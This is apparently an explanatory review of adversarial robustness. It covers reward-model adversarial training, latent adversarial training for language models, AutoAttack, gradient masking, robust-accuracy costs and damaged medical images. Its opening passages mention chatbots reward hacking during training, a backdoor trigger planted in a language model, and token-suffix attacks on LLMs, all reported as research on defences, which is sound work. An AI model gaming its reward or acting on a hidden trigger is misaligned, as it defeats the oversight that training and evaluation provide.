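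With the new reward models, chatbot training could continue for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The best chatbot produced during training was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit is stability. The reward models' average score on RewardBench, a standard test, hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain of 2.9 points on difficult conversations and a loss of 1.1 on easy ones.

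The procedure tripled the computation from 224 to 672 hours on one type of graphics processor. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made results worse, probably because the attack answers are similar to one another. The method also depends on the two reward models disagreeing. If both learned to reward length from the same human judgements, the attack is unlikely to find that cue, and RRM would be a better choice.

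### Perturbing internal activations

PGD can't change a word by a small amount, because text consists of separate tokens. Researchers get round this by changing the numbers inside the network, called activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f and a later part g, and train it with

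min over θ of E[max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)]

This is the usual adversarial objective with δ applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. The aim is to make the network robust to kinds of attack absent from training, since a change to the activations can reproduce the effect of many different inputs.

The researchers compared attacking activations during training with ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the input. They used a score that combines clean and robust performance. On ImageNet, with 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training, the improvement from attacking activations was 68% larger than the improvement from attacking the input. For a text classifier that had to detect descriptions of injuries, it was only 1.1% larger. Ordinary adversarial training usually made the image network more vulnerable to the new attacks, and some settings of both methods strengthened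 a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in a language model.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains against attacks that append a string of tokens to a text. Its training loss is the ordinary loss on the original text plus the loss under attack. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It gives computation per training step, relative to full training on perturbed activations.

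| Training | Clean accuracy | Successful attacks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 97% | – |
| Attacks on actual tokens | 100% | 58% | 22.5 |
| Perturbed activations, all weights | 95% | 2% | 1 |
| Perturbed activations, cheaper version | 98% | 15% | 0.84 |

The version that needs less computation trains a small correction to the activations, with 0.0066% as many weights as the full model. It also finds its attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed. It used an average of 29.6% less computation across three models, but the smaller models lost more robustness. On Pythia-1.4B, 33% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14% after full training. Removing half the neurons instead of a quarter raised the success rate to 89%, because the attacks used in training no longer worked on the full model.

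We can't infer much about a chatbot from a three-point drop in accuracy on film reviews, because a chatbot has to do many different things. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) warns that training on perturbed activations needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a language model much less useful. To limit this loss of usefulness, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random perturbations for only 20 training steps, then averages the weights with those of the original model. None of these experiments tests whether the model stops relying on a particular cue such as length, so developers would have to check that separately.

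### Choosing a method

| Method | Patterns removed | Guarantee | Training cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised pictures | Local texture | None | Repainting the dataset, then up to twice as many pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning can bring texture bias back |
| Noise, blur or mixed distortions | Detail that the distortions destroy | None | Very low | One distortion rarely protects against others |
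| Randomized smoothing | Patterns a short ℓ2 change can reverse | Yes, within a radius | Close to standard | Small radii, and up to 100,000 runs per picture |
| Generative classifier | Shortcuts less consistent than the real features | None, unless combined with smoothing | Two to three days on one graphics processor | Very slow to classify pictures |
| Adversarial training of reward models | Cues on which two reward models disagree | None | About three times normal | Misses cues that both models share |
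| Perturbed activations | Patterns that small internal changes can reverse | None | About three times the cost without attacks | Can make a general language model less useful |

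## Measuring what robust training costs and what it gains

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. When an attack fails on a picture, some other change within the budget might still fool the network, and a better attack may find it. A weak attack therefore exaggerates the gain in robust accuracy from robust training, but it doesn't affect the measured loss of clean accuracy, which is tested without an attack.

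### How AutoAttack works

Researchers usually guard against weak attacks by using AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) designed to run without tuning for each network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, their paper introducing it, traces many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the loss it maximizes.

The loss can fail for a purely numerical reason. A classifier gives each class a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities p. For a picture with the correct class y, the gradient of the ordinary loss is

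−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over the other classes i

Both parts shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain. If a two-class network gives a picture a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.88, so 1 − p_y is 0.12 and PGD has a clear direction to follow. Multiplying every score the network produces by 100 leaves its answers unchanged, but 1 − p_y drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. At the usual computer precision this rounds to zero, so PGD can no longer move and the network looks robust.

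AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the ordinary loss. APGD starts with a step of twice the budget. When the loss stops rising steadily, it halves the step and goes back to the best picture found so far.
2. APGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. In its basic form, this loss is the gap between the correct class's score and its strongest rival's, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with a minus sign. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged.
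3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, again with nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and needs no gradient. It gets 5,000 tries per picture.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack combines four attacks because some networks hold up much better against one attack than another. One CIFAR-10 network classified 89.5% of test pictures correctly under APGD with the ordinary loss but none under APGD with the new loss. Another classified 32.3% correctly under the best gradient attack and 20.4% under Square Attack.

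For plain adversarial training, the choice of attack matters much less. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 44.8% under the first attack alone and 44.0% under all four. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack built on a different principle that gave almost the same results as AutoAttack on leading RobustBench networks. The effect of the attack is less predictable after one-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step network that scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

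### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't point towards adversarial examples that exist nearby. *MUTEN* (2021) reports that seven of nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on masking. Masking can be unintentional. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in a fully differentiable network with no component that obviously breaks the gradient.

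AutoAttack can miss masking too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The table shows the defence's robust accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 as the researchers improved the attack.

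| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, but made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Plus gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Plus more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

The largest single gain came from altering pictures to fool a copy of the network that averaged the predictions, then trying those pictures on the real network. Averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise helped because any one draw can send the attack in a useless direction. None of these techniques was new. An evaluator who knows how a defence works can remove the part that obstructs the gradient, whereas running a fixed set of attacks leaves that part in place.

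Attack code can also have bugs, and one in the first version of this evaluation let changes grow to ten times the budget, so the researchers had to correct their results. They now recommend saving the altered pictures and using a separate program to check the size of each change and the network's answer.

### Warning signs

Several cheap checks can show that a robust accuracy is too high:

- A search without gradients succeeds more often than PGD, as Square Attack did above.
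- Pictures altered to fool a different network work better than a direct attack. The direct attack has access to the network's own weights, so it should win.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the pixels without limit. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked networks that read marks on ballots, one iterative attack with an unlimited budget still left 16%.
- The attack fails on a network that is vulnerable by construction. For this check, the evaluator retrains the last layer so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The original attack on the CrossMax defence passed only 60% of the time.

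Some of this can run automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a check that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups with known masking.

Random noise gives another test. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, where the error rate in noise fixes the ℓ2 distance d from a picture to its nearest error:

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

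Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the function used in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as long. For the nearest error to lie beyond the usual budget of 0.5, the classifier would have to misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

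Ford and colleagues found that real networks, though not linear, have their nearest errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts. A defence that really moves errors further away should therefore also improve accuracy in noise. The published defences they tested, all of which had vanishing gradients, brought no such improvement. The test can also wrongly suggest that a defence has failed. An adversarially trained MNIST network did resist small changes, but it scored 78.2% in heavy noise, while a standard network scored 96.9%. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to try stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove that the defence fails.

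A sound robustness result applies only to the kind of change the attacker was allowed to make. *Auto-ART* found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten networks from the leaderboard. Even for one kind of change, an attack can miss many cases that another finds. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a new few-pixel attack, which may change a handful of pixels by any amount, succeeded in 455 CIFAR-10 cases that an existing set of attacks missed, and failed in 263 where the older set succeeded. Running both the new attack and the older set, and counting a success by either, is safer.

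### The loss of clean accuracy across 186 networks

Papers on robust training usually report the robust network's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel added this comparison for the 186 RobustBench networks, using two references. The first is the best published accuracy of any ordinary network on the dataset. The second is the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design, which was available for 90 of the 186.

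| Benchmark | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

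(These figures come from the tables in the paper. Some of its figure captions give ranges that contradict them.)

The gap to the best ordinary network matters to someone who can choose any network. It overstates the accuracy lost to robust training itself, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs or more training data. The last column is a closer measure of that loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual reference accuracy is 96.0%, so a loss of 7.9 points means about three times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

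The last column may still be too low. About a quarter of the robust networks in the first row trained on extra data, while their standard counterparts did not. Raghunathan and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same extra images and found that standard training improved too. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took the reference accuracies from older training recipes, although newer ones exist.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 does much better than the average, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network and 2.4 points below that of a standard WideResNet-28-10, a smaller network from the same family as the robust one. Training at this level can take far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) note in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that the largest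 such pipelines use 300 million different pictures. The most robust network reaches only 75.1% clean and 44.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, and 78.8% and 62.1% on ImageNet.

All of these leading networks use MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This step could also obstruct an attack, so *MeanSparse* (2024) includes a test on a ResNet-18 using an attack designed to account for it. That attack lowered accuracy further than ordinary PGD did, but the network was still clearly more robust than without the step. The gain in robustness is therefore probably real but somewhat smaller than the gain measured with AutoAttack.

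Bunzel's networks date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results need the checks above before anyone treats them as records. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy and 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronise with one another. They start from random states, so the researchers used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks, with gradients averaged over 20 draws.

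The network passes some of the checks. Square Attack is less effective than the gradient attacks, and PGD lowers accuracy further as it takes more steps. But pictures altered to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the direct attack did. Its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that, and Habibi and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might reduce it further. A version with four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones scored 92.1% on clean pictures and 0.03% under attack. Until someone attacks this defence as thoroughly as the CrossMax defence was attacked, 75.28% is the safer figure for the state of the art.

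### Damaged medical images

A hospital is more likely to encounter a blurred slide or a badly adjusted scanner than an attacker, and fragile features may fail there too. Mouton and colleagues tested this by comparing standard training with adversarial training at 4/255 on five kinds of medical image. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so that common diagnoses don't dominate the result. The table shows the two datasets with the largest losses on clean images.

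| Images | Training | Clean | Damaged | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

The "damaged" score is an average over changes such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and altered contrast. Adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, and raised scores on damaged images by 8 to 33 points in most of them. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, where the adversarially trained network was not the best on damaged images.

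The robust tissue network did better under AutoAttack than on damaged slides. The attack picks the worst change within 4/255, but blur or altered contrast can change an image by far more. Robust accuracy at a small budget is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on damaged slides.

Results from networks trained only on fragile features help to explain the gain. These networks did far better than guessing on clean images, reaching 59% accuracy on PathMNIST, but mostly fell to just above guessing on damaged ones. So ordinary damage also destroys the features that adversarial training discourages. PneumoniaMNIST was again the exception. The network trained on its fragile features reached 81.62% accuracy on clean images, where guessing gives 50%, and remained accurate on damaged ones. A feature that an attacker can reverse with a tiny, carefully chosen change may survive blur or noise, since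 neither targets that feature.

The study has limits that matter for a hospital. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and all the damage to them was artificial. Mouton and colleagues also did not train a standard network on blurred and noisy images, which might have closed much of the gap. They did try a larger perturbation budget of 8/255, which lowered clean accuracy slightly further and left the overall pattern the same.

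### Fog, contrast and the frequencies a network uses

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes networks much less accurate on some kinds of damaged pictures. Ford and colleagues found that accuracy on pictures with the most severe loss of contrast fell from 85.7% with standard training to 55.3% with adversarial training. (Some accounts give these two numbers for fog.) In the heaviest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. In the lightest fog, the two networks were about eight points apart, roughly the same as on clean pictures, so the fog accounts for most of the 32-point gap in the heaviest fog.

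Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of image frequencies. Noise and pixelation mostly disturb fine detail, which is in the high frequencies, while fog and weak contrast mostly change the low ones. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so errors in that detail affect its predictions less. But the network then depends more on the broad layout and has less other information to use when fog changes it.

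They also tested the explanation without adversarial training, by putting a low-pass filter in front of a standard network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures, averaged over five levels of severity. The last column is for AutoAugment, a learned mixture of changes to the training pictures, from which the researchers removed those affecting brightness and contrast.

| Pictures | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
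|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 kinds | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Like adversarial training, the filter improved results on noise, blur and pixelation and worsened them on contrast and fog. This is good evidence that removing fine detail is enough to cause the pattern, but it doesn't show that frequency explains everything. Yin and colleagues had found that training on noise with the frequencies of fog made a network worse in fog. Weak contrast may also hurt simply because it shrinks the differences between light and dark, and a network trained to disregard small differences may then disregard part of the object.

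The medical and CIFAR-10 results are more consistent than the fog figures alone suggest. Averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, adversarial training also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 3.7 points. The gain was larger on tissue slides partly because the standard network's accuracy there was only 25%, compared with 77% on CIFAR-10. Mouton and colleagues report averages over the kinds of damage, so their results can't show whether the tissue network lost accuracy on contrast changes while gaining on noise and blur.

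Whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how the errors are averaged. A common score, mean corruption error, divides the network's error on each kind of damage by that of a standard network, then averages the ratios. Adversarial training scored 108, where 100 means no change and lower is better, even though its average accuracy rose. Its error rose from 10.0% to 27.4% in fog, a ratio of 2.7, and fell from 43.2% to 19.8% with glass blur, a ratio of 0.46. The glass blur change affects more pictures, but the fog change moves the score further. For someone who knows which damage to expect, the errors on those kinds of damage are more useful than either average.

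AutoAugment had the best average accuracy and lost no accuracy on clean images. It gives almost no protection against deliberate attacks, but it is the better first choice for dealing with bad weather or poor cameras.

File formats can also distort these tests. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures. It scored 57% on the heaviest noise when a program added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published version of the same test, which is stored as JPEG files. Compression had altered the noise in ways people can hardly see. Test pictures should therefore go through the same processing as the pictures the system will receive in use.

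### Gradients that look meaningful

Adversarial training also changes a network's saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly it affects the score of the predicted class. Mouton and colleagues show such maps for a CT slice of a right kidney. The robust network's map concentrates on anatomy around the kidney and stays much the same after an attack, while the standard network's map looks almost like random noise and changes a great deal.

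Doctors may find the first map easier to trust, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Yin and colleagues point out that changes made to fool adversarially trained networks are mostly low-frequency. Researchers deliberately design methods for visualizing what a network responds to so that they favour low frequencies, because the resulting pictures look meaningful. The robust network's gradients may look sensible for the same reason, whether or not the network has learned anything relevant about kidneys.

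The CrossMax defence shows that a network can have meaningful gradients without being robust. When an attack on it starts from a blank image and targets "cat", the result has the features of a cat. Its designers took this as a sign of robustness, but Zhang and colleagues then attacked it and reduced its accuracy to 11%.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* reports that adversarial training shifts networks from relying on texture toward relying on shape. This agrees with the frequency results, since fine texture is mostly high-frequency detail. But the edge-map experiments by Mummadi and colleagues showed that relying more on shape doesn't by itself help networks classify corrupted images.

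### Losses that an average hides

VanillaBench and the medical study report averages over classes. An average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 could mean a loss of 7.9 points in each of the ten classes, or 39.5 points in two classes and none in the other eight. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it gives each class equal weight but still combines them into one number. A loss concentrated in two classes would be far worse if those classes were a tumour and the healthy tissue it resembles. Comparisons of robust and standard networks should therefore list clean and robust accuracy for every class, with enough test pictures per class to tell a real loss from chance.

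Clean accuracy on the original task is also a poor guide to how useful a network will be as a starting point for another task. The new task might depend on the fine detail that robust training discarded, or on the broad structure that it kept. Researchers can compare networks quickly by retraining only the last layer of each, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, on the same examples from the new task, and measuring accuracy on clean and damaged pictures.

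### A decision for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants a network to sort tissue slides into the nine PathMNIST classes. Assume that the classes are equally common and that the damage resembles the damage in the medical study. If a share q of the slides is damaged, adversarial training gains 20.9 points on that share and loses 12.5 points on the rest. It pays when

20.9·q > 12.5·(1 − q)

which means when q is above 37%. For the retinal scans the same calculation gives 24%.

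| Damaged slides | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 82.2% | 73.1% |
| 37% | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 56.7% | 60.9% |

A laboratory with 10% damaged slides should keep standard training, which gets nine more slides right in every hundred than robust training does. But it shouldn't accept either network's answer on a damaged slide, because even the robust network is wrong on more than half of them. A program that flags slides with blur or poor contrast for rescanning would help more. If it flagged four in five damaged slides and no good ones, the standard network would be right on about 87% of the remaining slides.

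The calculation changes if someone might alter the files on purpose, for example to support a false insurance claim. Under attack, the standard network classifies no slides correctly, while the robust one classifies 57.5% correctly. If every mistake does equal harm, adversarial training becomes the better choice once attackers alter about 18% of the slides, which is far more than seems likely. If an error caused by an attack does as much harm as ten ordinary ones, the threshold falls to about 2%. The laboratory should first consider digitally signing each file at the scanner, which would protect against later changes without lowering accuracy.

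If the laboratory faces no attacker, the next step is to retrain the standard network on pictures altered in varied ways, since AutoAugment improved accuracy on most kinds of damage on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. The laboratory can then compare all the candidates, class by class, on slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. If the augmented network still scores near 25% on that hospital's damaged slides, and there are too many damaged slides to rescan, adversarial training at 4/255 is worth the 12-point loss in accuracy.
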